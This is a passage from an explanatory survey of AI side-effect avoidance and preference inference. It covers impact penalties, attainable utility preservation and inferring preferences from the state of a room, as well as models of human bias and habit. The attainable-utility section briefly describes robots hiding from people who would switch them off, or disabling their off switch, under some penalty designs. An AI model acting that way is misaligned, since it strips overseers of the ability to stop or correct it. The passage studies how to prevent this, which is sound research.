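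Comparing the room with how it would be if the robot had done nothing removes that incentive, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But this inaction baseline creates another problem if the robot earns a reward for taking a vase off the belt before it falls and breaks. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the robot is penalised for as long as the vase stays intact. After collecting its reward, the robot can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

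Turner and colleagues introduced a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that one step. The robot is penalised once for the rescue and gains nothing by undoing it. To catch delayed effects, the program also simulates what would happen after each choice if the robot then did nothing.

This approach can still fail to prevent side effects. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), a robot opens the front door on its way to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The robot receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so it has no reason to close it. Doing nothing can also be a poor reference point. If the driver of a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so spilling coffee on the seats is not penalised when compared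 with that outcome.

### Keeping options open

The other choice is how to measure the departure from the baseline. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, measures how many options the robot has lost. Let R(x; y) be the largest expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the robot needs to get from state x to state y, and γ is a discount of at most 1. With γ = 1, R is simply the robot's best chance of ever reaching y. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states x in the set S:

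d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Suppose a room has three vases that the robot can break but not mend, and nothing else about the room matters. While every vase is whole, the robot can reach all eight possible states. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only the four states with that vase broken, so the penalty is 4/8. After it breaks all three, it can reach only one state, and the penalty is 7/8. If the penalty depended only on whether the robot could restore the baseline, it would be 1 in both cases, and a robot that had to break one vase would have no reason to spare the others.

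Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner (2018) proposed in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, replaces states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. In the 2019 version, the penalty for action a is

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where ∅ means doing nothing and Qᵢ is the total reward the robot could earn under auxiliary function i if it acted perfectly afterwards. In one of Turner's examples, a robot can knock over a paint bucket or enter a closet through a one-way door. The four auxiliary goals are to have paint on the floor, to have no paint on it, to be in the closet and to be outside it. Spilling the paint rules out one of the four, for an average penalty of 1/4. Entering the closet rules out both staying outside and spilling the paint, so it costs 1/2.

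AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. A robot that hides from people who are about to switch it off keeps more options than it would by doing nothing, so penalising only losses would not discourage hiding. Krakovna and colleagues found that, with the inaction baseline, both measures let a robot disable its off switch when they penalised only losses, but not when they penalised any change. They warn that penalising gains can also discourage improvements that people want.

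The auxiliary functions don't have to resemble anything people care about. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random and found that five were enough to prevent side effects in a small gridworld. They conclude that the ability to achieve one goal is closely tied to the ability to achieve others.

### Impact penalties since 2019

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of living cells grow and die. The robot earned points for tasks such as building grey patterns, and the researchers separately measured how much it disturbed green ones. AUP used a single auxiliary reward function, produced by a neural network from random exploration. In the task where cells appeared at random, the robot with AUP earned 111% of the reward that the same learning program earned without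 a penalty, and caused 39% of the side effects. With a simple penalty on changes from the starting state, it usually earned nothing. In a static task where the robot removed red cells, however, AUP prevented only a quarter of the side effects and the simple penalty did much better. AUP's advantage therefore depends on how much the environment changes by itself.

Krakovna and colleagues gave the approach a firmer theoretical basis in their 2020 paper. They argued that side effects matter because people may want the robot to do other tasks later, so they rewarded it for remaining able to do them. They defined a robot as having an incentive to interfere if, with no task to do, it could get more reward by departing from the baseline policy than by following it. They proved that their method removes this incentive in deterministic environments, but left open how to choose the baseline.

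Turner came to see AUP mainly as a way to stop a robot from gaining power, and included it in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Other researchers have built it into larger designs. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks limited impact fourth of five objectives, below obeying people, keeping the off switch working and telling the truth, but above the task itself. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies a similar penalty to language-model agents, but replaces the auxiliary rewards with scores from other programs. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only harmful changes.

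As *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out, one weakness of AUP and the future-task method is that they preserve the agent's options rather than people's. If a tall robot puts Alice's glasses on a high shelf, she may no longer be able to reach them, even though the robot's own options hardly change.

Outside a gridworld, someone has to choose which changes to penalise, much as a designer has to choose features for RLSP. Every step a robot takes moves countless air molecules, and a measure that weighted all physical differences equally would mostly reflect that movement.

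### Six gridworld tests

Shah and colleagues object that penalties discourage changes people want as well as changes they don't. They also argue that doing nothing seems safe only because people have already arranged the room to suit themselves, a fact RLSP uses directly. Turner and colleagues nearly agree, noting that each baseline assumes something about how the environment came to favour the correct goal, and that the starting-state baseline assumes it was arranged that way from the beginning.

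Shah and colleagues compared four robots. One followed its instruction alone, and the others each added one of three safeguards, the deviation penalty, relative reachability or RLSP. They did not test AUP. They tuned the balance between instruction and safeguard for each method. In these first tests, they gave RLSP Alice's starting point.

| Environment | Instruction alone | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | RLSP |
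|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room with vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | Succeeds | Succeeds if the penalty is small | Succeeds if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

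In the vase room, all three safeguards kept the robot from breaking the vase. The deviation penalty penalises breaking it because that changes a feature, and relative reachability does so because every state with an intact vase becomes unreachable. RLSP inferred that Alice had been avoiding the vase.

The second room adds a toy train that runs around a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. With the deviation penalty, the robot broke the train immediately. The train's position is one of the features, so a moving train keeps departing from the observed state, and breaking it stops the movement. Relative reachability protected the train because the robot could not repair it once it was broken. RLSP also protected the train. It gave no weight to the train's position because no preference about position helped to explain the observed state of the room.

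Krakovna and colleagues had expected RLSP to interfere in changing environments because it uses the starting state as its reference. The train test is evidence against this when the robot can predict the change. None of the six tests involved another person making an irreversible change, like the customer eating sushi, so they don't show whether RLSP would interfere in that case.

In the apple test, the robot had no instruction. Alice had already put two apples in a basket, and there were three apple trees nearby. Under the deviation penalty, the robot's reward could never rise above zero, so it did nothing, and with relative reachability it didn't pick any apples either. With RLSP, the robot inferred that apples were better in the basket than on the trees, and harvested them. Shah and colleagues are unsure whether this is desirable, because a robot might pursue a task it has inferred instead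 of the one Alice has given it.

The battery test involves a side effect that Alice wants. The train stops if it runs for ten steps without a new battery. There were two batteries when Alice started and one when the robot arrived. The robot is told to keep the train running and stand at the purple door in the easy version, but only to stand at the door in the hard version. Both penalties counted using the last battery as damage, so the robots with those penalties let the train stop in the hard version. RLSP inferred from the missing battery and the running train that Alice wanted the train to run, so its robot delivered the last one.

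RLSP also inferred that Alice disliked batteries, because a wish to get rid of batteries explains the state of the room almost as well as a wish to keep the train running. The error did no harm here, since delivering a battery satisfies both wishes, but a robot that could throw batteries away might do so.

The far-away vase stood on the robot's route but nowhere near Alice's, so RLSP gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot using it broke the vase. The penalties for change don't depend on where Alice has walked, and the robots using them went around the vase.

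Shah and colleagues designed these few small environments to show particular properties of RLSP. The apple test is weak evidence against impact penalties, which aren't meant to discover new tasks. The hard battery case and the far-away vase are more informative because they show opposite errors. The penalties protected a battery that Alice wanted the robot to use, while RLSP failed to protect a vase that she never had a chance to break.

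### Where Alice started, and how long ago

A robot will rarely have data on where Alice began, so Shah and colleagues repeated the tests with every starting state equally likely. This uncertainty improved the result, and RLSP avoided the far-away vase, because the algorithm now accounted for more possible pasts. If Alice had started at the purple door, her shortest route to the black door would have gone through the vase, so the intact vase was evidence that she had avoided it.

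Elsewhere, uncertainty mostly weakened the inferred preferences without changing whether the robot succeeded. RLSP gave broken vases a smaller penalty because Alice stayed away from them in many of the added pasts. It gave apples in the basket a smaller reward because some might have been there before she started. The small preference for carpets disappeared because RLSP now accounted for many routes that did not cross them. In the battery room, it even gave a slight positive weight to the train losing power, but the robot still delivered the battery.

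Shah and colleagues also gave RLSP wrong values of T, the number of steps Alice has been acting, again with an unknown starting state. When T was too small, performance fell because one or two actions could serve many goals. When T was too large, RLSP still learned what the robot should not do, but it became worse at learning what Alice wanted done.

The same two apples in a basket can suggest that Alice likes picking apples or that she avoids it, depending on T, the number of moments she had. Suppose that at each moment she either picks an apple, which gives her a one-time reward of θ, or does something else worth 0, and that β is 1. If she picked two apples in three moments, the best-fitting θ is 0.69. If she picked two in 100 moments, it is −3.89, because someone who was indifferent would have picked about 50.

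The battery room had a similar problem. If Alice had been acting for 100 steps, she must have waited until the 98th to supply the battery, and no reward function explains such a delay well. In these tests, a robot with the wrong T did, at worst, about as well as it would have with its instruction alone. Shah and colleagues warn that this may not hold outside gridworlds, where people make long plans and a robot may see the result of only part of a plan.

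### When the instruction conflicts with the room

RLSP's status quo bias becomes a problem when Alice asks for a change. Suppose a sealed parcel is next to the vase, and Alice has had three chances to open it but hasn't. By the same calculation as for the vase, RLSP gives an opened parcel a weight of about −0.92. If Alice then asks the robot to open it, her instruction gives an opened parcel a weight of 1.

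With the additive method, which weights the instruction by λ, the robot opens the parcel only if λ is above 0.92. Raising λ further gives the vase less protection.

The Bayesian method, which puts the instruction into the prior, centres the weight for an opened parcel on 1 and the weight for a broken vase on 0. The result depends on the width of the prior:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Weight for an opened parcel | Weight for a broken vase |
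|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.49 | −0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | −0.40 |

The robot opens the parcel with the narrower prior but not with the wider one, though the narrower prior also leads it to give the vase less than half as much weight. Choosing the prior's width therefore involves much the same trade-off as choosing λ.

The additive method has the practical advantage of also working when the instruction and the inferred reward use different features. Neither method removes the conflict, because both treat the sealed parcel and the whole vase as the same kind of evidence. Alice may not have got around to opening the parcel, but she wants the vase whole whatever else she is doing.

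Shah and colleagues suggest separating Alice's task from standing conditions, such as not breaking vases, and combining the new instruction only with the standing conditions. If several people with different tasks had shaped the room, their goals would have those conditions in common. Shah and colleagues left this for future work.

Shah does not regard RLSP as a replacement for impact penalties. Some of those penalties aim to prevent catastrophe even when the robot's goal is badly wrong, whereas RLSP aims to prevent some bad outcomes and to teach a robot more about what people want without giving them extra work. He also opposes using the inferred reward as the robot's whole goal, because without a good model of the mistakes people make, a robot that follows that reward can't do better than they did.

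He doubts, though, that any penalty can be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still leave the robot useful. A reader of *Towards a New Impact Measure* observed that a penalty of 1.01 on every action would meet all but one of the proposal's criteria. Since no task in that proposal is worth more than 1, the robot would never do anything. High penalties had similar effects in Turner and colleagues' experiments. In the 2019 gridworlds, the robot never reached the goal when the penalty weight was above 1, and in SafeLife it stopped moving when the weight was high enough. It did useful work in both at lower weights, so the difficulty is finding a safe and useful weight before the robot causes any damage.

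### Asking Alice

The robot could also ask Alice what she wants. Shah and colleagues suggest that it tell her when her instruction conflicts with the preferences it has inferred. Asking would also help with the far-away vase. RLSP's best estimate is near zero both when Alice doesn't care about something and when the room contains no evidence about it. The version of RLSP that samples many values of θ could distinguish these cases, so the robot could ask before it walked through the vase.

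She can't answer questions about everything in the house, so the robot has to choose its questions well. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) study a robot that has already seen a person demonstrate a task. Someone showing it how to carry coffee might keep the cup away from a laptop but give little thought to how close the cup comes to a bystander. The robot sorts features such as these distances into those the person taught well, those they taught poorly and those that don't matter. It keeps what it learned about the first group, discards what it learned about the second and assumes weights near zero for the third. It then shows the person two possible movements that differ mainly in the poorly taught features and asks which is better.

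In simulation, this method achieved 13% more reward after five questions than a standard method that kept all its conclusions from the demonstrations. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. In a study with 12 people, the robot learned better when it used this method or told them which feature to consider, and best when it did both. The test was easier than real use, because the researchers told participants what the robot should achieve and gave the robot the correct list of poorly taught features.

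Directing people's attention also had a drawback. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, the guided answers helped at first, but performance then declined. People who consider only the distance to a bystander don't show how they would weigh it against the safety of the laptop. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the feature the robot had named.

Like RLSP, the method needs a list of candidate features, but Merker and colleagues allow a separate β for each feature. A person can therefore be careful about the laptop and inattentive to the bystander while caring about both. With a single β, as in RLSP, the robot would conclude that this person cares less about the bystander.

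## The case for richer models of human choice

Merker and colleagues depart slightly from the Boltzmann-rational model by allowing a separate β for each feature. Other researchers go further, because the mistakes in the model differ from human ones in two ways. The model's mistakes are independent, so if the robot knows Alice's reward function and the present state, her earlier mistakes don't help it predict her next one. In the model, Alice is also less likely to make a mistake the more reward it would lose her.

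Human mistakes are often consistent and harmful. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, mention physicians who fix on an initial diagnosis of asthma and discount later signs of heart failure. High stakes don't prevent either error. A robot that assumed the smoker was Boltzmann-rational would conclude from the daily cigarettes that the smoker wants to smoke.

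This conclusion does little harm if the robot only has to predict behaviour. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* points out that any pattern of behaviour can be reproduced by some cost function, so a model that assigns cigarettes a high reward will predict smoking well. But Evans and colleagues warn that a model can predict well and still fail to identify what a person values. A robot that used the inferred reward to help the smoker would buy them more cigarettes.

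### Routes that are nearly the same

One problem with the Boltzmann-rational rule is that its predictions depend on how options are counted. Suppose Alice can pass the vase on the left or on the right, and both routes are equally good. The rule gives each a probability of 50%. If the robot distinguishes three slightly different routes on the right, there are four options with a probability of 25% each. Alice's preferences haven't changed, but the predicted probability that she goes left has halved. Real movements form a continuum, so some regions always contain more near-duplicates than others.

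Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, correct for this by dividing the weight of each trajectory by the number of trajectories that resemble it:

p(τ) ∝ exp(r(τ)) / Σ s(τ, τ′)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and r(τ) is the total reward of trajectory τ. The function s measures how similar the features of two trajectories are, and the sum runs over all trajectories τ′, including τ itself. If s is 1 for identical trajectories and 0 for unrelated ones, the example works out as follows:

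| Similarity between the routes on the right | Weight of each route on the right | Probability of going left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 40% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 50% |

If none of the options are similar, LESS gives the same answer as the Boltzmann-rational rule. If the three routes are fully similar, it treats them as one option and divides that option's probability among them.

Bobu and colleagues tested the two rules on 80 people who chose paths across a small grid with an obstacle in the middle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% of people went left. Another group saw two more good paths on the right, and 41% of them went left. For this second group, the Boltzmann-rational rule predicted 23% and LESS predicted 47.5%. Only the Boltzmann prediction differed significantly from the result, although the group had just 37 people. LESS's prediction assumed that the three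 paths on the right were exact duplicates, but people seem to have treated them as slightly different.

Miscounting options also distorts what a robot learns. Suppose a robot assigns equal probability to Alice being indifferent and to her preferring the right by 1 point, and she takes one of the three routes on the right. The Boltzmann-rational rule raises the probability that she prefers the right from 50% to 54%. With full similarity, LESS raises it to 59%, the same as if there had been one route on each side. If the possible preference is instead for the left, and she takes the only route there, the Boltzmann-rational rule gives 66% and LESS still gives 59%. A robot using the Boltzmann-rational rule therefore learns too little from choices with many near-duplicates and too much from choices with few or none.

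LESS is an improvement only if people choose this way. In simulations, the robot inferred preferences better with LESS when the simulated people followed LESS, and better with the Boltzmann-rational rule when they followed that. Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm as it carried a coffee mug. No program can list every movement an arm could make, so the researchers compared each demonstration with a random sample of movements. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, the preferences inferred from a single demonstration varied less from sample to sample with LESS, as long as the samples contained 100 movements or fewer. When the researchers combined all 12 demonstrations, the Boltzmann-rational rule was more consistent. They didn't know the people's true preferences, so they couldn't tell which rule was more accurate.

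The vase example contains near-duplicates too. In four of its eight pasts, Alice breaks the vase at the first choice, and these pasts differ only in what she does afterwards, when there is nothing left to break. If LESS treats pasts as duplicates when the vase is broken for the same number of steps, p(intact | θ) changes from 1/(1 + x + 2x² + 4x³) to 1/(1 + x + x² + x³). The robot's probability that Alice wants the vase whole then falls from 0.80 to 0.70.

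RLSP's formula, which counts every past, is the better one if Alice decides step by step. If she picks a whole route before she sets off, the four pasts are versions of one careless plan and should not be counted separately.

### Mistakes that depend on the situation

A single β makes Alice equally careful everywhere, although she may be attentive in the kitchen and careless in a dark hallway. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* replaces β with a function β(s), which is a weighted sum of features, like the reward. The probability of a trajectory becomes

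p(τ) ∝ exp(Σ β(s) θ·f(s))

where the sum runs over the states Alice visits. One person's behaviour can't separate β(s) from the reward, just as it can't separate β from θ. The method therefore needs several people who share a reward function but differ in β(s), such as players who receive the same instructions for a game. In a gridworld, a program recovered both sets of weights from behaviour that the model itself had generated. The paper has no results from human players.

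Because the formula multiplies the reward in state s by β(s), a low value in the hallway also makes Alice behave as though a broken vase there matters less to her. To model her as clumsier in the hallway without changing what she values, the robot could use β(s) in her policy instead, with the probability of each action proportional to exp(β(s) Q(s, a)).

Horter and colleagues vary β from one choice to the next. They work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. People compare two responses, and a program uses the Boltzmann-rational rule to infer a reward function from their choices. Horter and colleagues give each comparison its own β:

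β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(c − D)))

D is the estimated probability that a cognitive bias influenced the choice, c is a threshold, and k sets how sharply β falls as D rises past c. With k = 10 and c = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.2 has a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 has a β of 0.05.

A second language model estimates D from both the question and the answer a person chose. In a well-known puzzle, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Someone who avoids this mistake keeps a high β, even though the question makes it likely.

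In their main test, Horter and colleagues used about 29,000 questions and simulated people who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained with the varying β chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training and less than 2% after training with β fixed at 1. The result depended on the second model detecting the bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases it detected best, and by at most 1 point for the four it detected little better than chance. The researchers had corrected the second model's systematic errors with 20 labelled examples of each bias.

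Lowering β makes the program treat a biased choice as nearly random and learn little from it, even though a bias that always pushes in one direction is predictable. Someone must also decide which choices to discount, and Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a language model overrides the preferences people express. The method would be hard to apply to a room, because the robot sees only the combined result of Alice's choices and can't check each one for bias.

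### Planning with a bias

A model of the bias itself can use biased choices as evidence. Chan and colleagues call any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour a planner. They build biased planners by changing one part of the ordinary Bellman equation:

V(s) = max Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r + γV(s′)]

The maximum is over actions and the sum is over next states. The reward for the step is r, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

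| Bias | Change to the equation |
|---|---|
| Random error | Replace the maximum with the average Σ x exp(βx) / Σ exp(βx), where x is the worth of each action |
| Illusion of control | Replace each probability P with Pⁿ, rescaled to add up to 1 |
| Optimism or pessimism | Multiply each P by exp(ω(r + γV(s′))), rescaled to add up to 1 |
| Loss aversion | Replace a gain r with ln(1 + r), and a loss with −c ln(1 + \|r\|) |
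| Caring only about the best moment | Replace r + γV(s′) with the larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV(s′) |
| Short-sightedness | Lower γ, or plan only h steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Replace r + γV(s′) with (r + V(s′)) / (1 + kV(s′)) |

Suppose Alice is moving the vase to a higher shelf, and there is a 10% chance that it will slip and break. With an illusion of control of n = 2, she plans as if the chance were 1.2%. If she would lose 2 points for a broken vase, she plans as if the chance were 1.5% when she is optimistic (ω = 1) and 45% when she is pessimistic (ω = −1).

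The illusion of control is the same whatever Alice wants, but optimism depends on her preferences. An optimist who doesn't care about the vase estimates the risk correctly, while one who loves it underestimates the risk and may move the vase anyway. A robot that finds the vase in pieces below the shelf should therefore be slower to conclude that Alice didn't care about it if she is an optimist.

Under loss aversion with c = 2, gaining 1 point feels like 0.69 and losing 1 point feels like −1.39. The logarithm also dulls large losses, so losing 10 points feels only about 3.5 times as bad as losing 1. Ignoring such biases can make inference harmful. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational could be worse than making no inference at all.

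Hyperbolic discounting makes people change their minds as a reward gets closer. Evans and colleagues multiply the value of an outcome d days away by 1/(1 + kd). With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, less than $100 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today, more than the $3.23 for $100 in 30 days. A person with these preferences plans to wait for the larger sum but takes the smaller one when day 30 comes.

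How such a person behaves depends on whether she foresees this. Evans and colleagues define the expected worth of action a in state s, at a delay of d steps, as

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

U is the immediate reward, E is the average over what may happen next, and a′ is the action she expects to take after that. She chooses by the Boltzmann-rational rule, using EU as the value of each action. A naive planner works out a′ with a delay of d + 1, as though she will still weigh rewards as she does today. A sophisticated planner uses a delay of 0, because that is how she will actually choose when the time comes.

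In an invented example with k = 1, a doughnut is worth 10 points on arrival at the shop and −6 one step later. A meal at a vegetarian café is worth 4 on arrival and 6 one step later, so its undiscounted total is 10, compared with 4 for the doughnut. When a naive planner is three steps from the doughnut shop and five from the café, the discounted totals are 1.30 for the doughnut and 1.52 for the meal, so she sets off for the café. Her route passes the doughnut shop. When she reaches its door, the café is still two steps away, and the discounted totals are 7 for the doughnut and 2.83 for the meal, so she goes in. A sophisticated planner expects this and may take a longer route that avoids the shop.

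False beliefs can produce the same longer route. Someone may have walked towards a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed, and then settled for the café. To allow for this, Evans and colleagues replace the true state in the person's planning with a probability distribution over states, which she updates by Bayes' rule as she sees more. Their program then calculates the probability of different combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise, given what the person did.

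In one test, the simulated person went to a doughnut shop twice and to the vegetarian café once, taking the long route to the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts. The fuller model gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, because the long route suggested that she was avoiding temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also thought she preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. That is close to an even split, and Evans and colleagues had no better standard than human judgment for checking their model. Still, the test shows that a reasonable observer may think a person prefers something other than the option she picks most often.

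### Habits

The biased planners still treat each day's random errors as independent. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, object that people behave consistently from day to day. Their example is someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the robot already knows that the person wants a short walk, the Boltzmann-rational model predicts route B on the fifth day with the same confidence as on the first.

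Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential rule to whole policies instead of single trajectories:

p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. A person draws one policy and keeps it, so each action is evidence of how she will act later. After she has taken route A for four days, policies that favour it are much more probable, so the robot predicts that she will take it again.

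There are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that produces a different policy for each random input vector. The training favours policies that earn high rewards and differ from one another. A second network predicts a person's next action from their past actions.

They tested the method on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann-rational model predicted players' actions no better than random guessing. The policy distribution predicted them nearly as well as a model trained on recordings of other people playing in the same kitchens, even though it had seen no human play before each game and had less than three minutes to adapt. When paired with a simulated human trained on human play, programs that used the policy distribution to choose their actions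 also cooperated better than programs based on the Boltzmann-rational model.

The researchers gave their model the correct reward function in these tests. They argue that a model must be able to explain behaviour when the reward is known before it can recover an unknown reward. They expect the policy distribution to do better at this, but left that test to future work. Their model also corrects only one of the two faults. It allows for repeated mistakes, but a habit that loses a lot of reward is still exponentially less likely than one that loses little, so the model would still have trouble with the smoker.

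### People who are still learning what they like

All these models assume that Alice knows her own preferences. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider someone who is still discovering which films she enjoys. A robot that watches her try several genres could mistake her experiments for preferences.

They study two models of a learner. A no-regret learner may choose badly at first, but her average loss of reward per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. Her total loss after T choices stays below some function f(T) that grows more slowly than T. A Boltzmann-rational learner picks option a at time t with probability proportional to exp(β R̂ₜ(a)), where R̂ₜ(a) is her current estimate of how much she likes it. Her estimates approach the true values over time.

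When the human is a no-regret learner, the robot can learn which option she likes best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the robot always predicts that her latest choice is her favourite, its total loss is at most 1 + f(T). But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can be sure of learning how much she likes everything else. Someone who watches a thriller every night might dislike all other films or like them just as much, and her behaviour would be the same either way.

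A Boltzmann-rational learner reveals more because she still chooses the other options occasionally. The robot can estimate her preference for each option by taking the logarithm of how often she has picked it, subtracting the average logarithm and dividing by β. If she has watched 60 thrillers, 30 comedies and 10 westerns, the estimates at β = 1 are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. Her early experiments distort these estimates, but the distortion fades as she learns. The proof holds only if the robot knows β and has seen her choose every option at least once, and the guarantee is weaker if she picks some options very rarely.

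Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove these results for a robot that watches every choice in order, but the state of a room may not show that order. For example, a shelf with ten westerns may belong to someone who loves them, or to someone who bought them all in her first month and hasn't opened one since.

### Another planner in the same inference

RLSP can use any of these planners because its likelihood depends on θ only through Alice's policy. The robot replaces the Boltzmann-rational policy with another planner's policy, then adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that end in the observed room, as before.

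Suppose Alice weighs only the state that immediately follows each choice. In the vase example, a careful choice is then worth 0 and a careless one is worth θ, however many steps remain. She is careful with probability 1/(1 + x) each time, where x is again e^θ, so

p(intact | θ) = 1 / (1 + x)³

At θ = −1 this is 0.391, compared with 0.544 for an Alice who plans ahead. The short-sighted Alice breaks the vase more often because she ignores all the later steps she would spend with a broken one.

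For a creature of habit, the policy distribution has a simple extreme case in which Alice is either always careful or always careless. The careless habit breaks the vase at the first choice and costs three broken steps, so the vase stays intact with probability 1/(1 + x³). Loss aversion with c = 2 changes the reward for each broken step from −1 to −1.39, and the original formula then applies with the new value. With the same three attitudes as before, each equally likely at the start, the planners compare as follows:

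| How Alice chooses | p(intact) if she wants it whole | p(intact) if she is indifferent | p(intact) if she wants it broken | Belief that she wants it whole, after seeing it intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational, planning ahead | 0.544 | 0.125 | 0.010 | 0.80 |
| Weighs only the next state | 0.391 | 0.125 | 0.019 | 0.73 |
| Loss-averse | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.023 | 0.82 |
| Chooses among routes by LESS | 0.644 | 0.250 | 0.032 | 0.70 |
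| Always careful or always careless | 0.953 | 0.500 | 0.047 | 0.64 |

Habit makes the most difference. In the original example, most of the evidence that Alice cares about the vase came from assuming that an indifferent Alice tosses a new coin at every step, and so is unlikely to be careful three times in a row. If she instead tosses the coin once and sticks with the result out of habit, an intact vase is much less surprising, and so is weaker evidence that she cares.

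The intact vase suggests that Alice values it under every planner in the table, but for other objects the inference can depend on the planner. Suppose the robot finds a dead plant. Watering it would have taken immediate effort but made no visible difference for a week. If Alice plans ahead, the dead plant suggests that she didn't care much about it. If she considers only the next state, she would have let it die however much she wanted it to live, so its death isn't evidence that she didn't care.

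Some planners need changes to the algorithm as well. RLSP's score for each action comes from the soft Bellman equations, so a new planner needs its own formula for how its policy changes with θ. A planner that always takes the best action according to its biased calculation has no useful gradient, because its policy stays the same over a range of weights and then jumps. The robot can add some randomness to the planner's choices or compare a list of candidate weights instead. To model habits, the robot has to calculate the probability of the room's state for each policy Alice might have and then average the results.

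### Inference from summaries

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, offer a more general solution that doesn't need a gradient. Their example is a commuter who chooses her route partly for the scenery, while the observer knows only how long each journey took. In their method, a summary function σ turns a complete trajectory into whatever the observer sees. For the commuter it gives the duration, and for RLSP it would give the final state of the room. The likelihood of a summary y is

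p(y | θ) = Σ p(y | τ) p(τ | θ)

The sum runs over all possible trajectories. For a room, p(y | τ) is 1 if the trajectory ends in the observed state and 0 otherwise, which gives RLSP's formula again.

Kangasrääsiö and Kaski calculate this likelihood in three ways. The exact method lists every trajectory that could have produced the summary, so the computation it needs grows exponentially with their length. RLSP avoids this because its summary is a single state, so it can work forwards one step at a time.

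The Monte Carlo method simulates many trajectories for a given θ and averages p(y | τ) over them. In the vase example, about 125 of 1,000 simulated pasts would leave the vase intact if Alice were indifferent, which gives the correct probability of 0.125. The method needs only a simulator of the environment, not a formula for its dynamics, but it works poorly for rare observations. If Alice made ten choices instead of three, only about one of the 1,000 simulated pasts would match, and possibly none would. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski suggest adding a small constant to the estimate so that an unlucky sample doesn't rule out a reward function.

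The third method, approximate Bayesian computation, counts a simulation as a match if it is close enough to the real state. The program summarizes each simulation, measures how far that summary is from the summary of the real state, and estimates the probability that the difference is below a threshold ε. For example, a robot might count a simulated room as a match if no more than two of its 20 objects are out of place. Matches become much more common, but someone has to decide which differences matter, as the designer of an impact penalty does.

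Each value of θ requires a new policy and a new set of simulations, so the program can't try many values. It fits a smooth statistical surface to those it has tried and uses the surface to choose the next one. In small gridworlds where the observer knew only the starting cell and the number of steps, both approximate methods recovered the reward weights about as accurately as the exact one. In one typical case, the results clearly showed the ratio between the weights but not their overall scale, as with RLSP.

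Kangasrääsiö and Kaski also applied approximate Bayesian computation to data from people searching for an item in a computer menu. The data consisted of how long each search took and whether the item was in the menu. Their model of the user had three unknown quantities, and the best estimates were 260 milliseconds for each look at the menu, 50 milliseconds to select an item, and an 80% chance that the user remembered the whole menu.

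The user in this model does as well as she can with slow eyes and an imperfect memory. She is not Boltzmann-rational, and she has no bias in the sense of Chan and colleagues. The method treats her visual and memory limits the same way as reward weights, so it can estimate both together.

The fitted model reproduced the average search times well but not the eye movements behind them:

| Average per search | Model | People |
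|---|---|---|
| Time, item present | 980 ms | 970 ms |
| Time, item absent | 430 ms | 470 ms |
| Eye movements, item present | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Eye movements, item absent | 1.4 | 1.9 |

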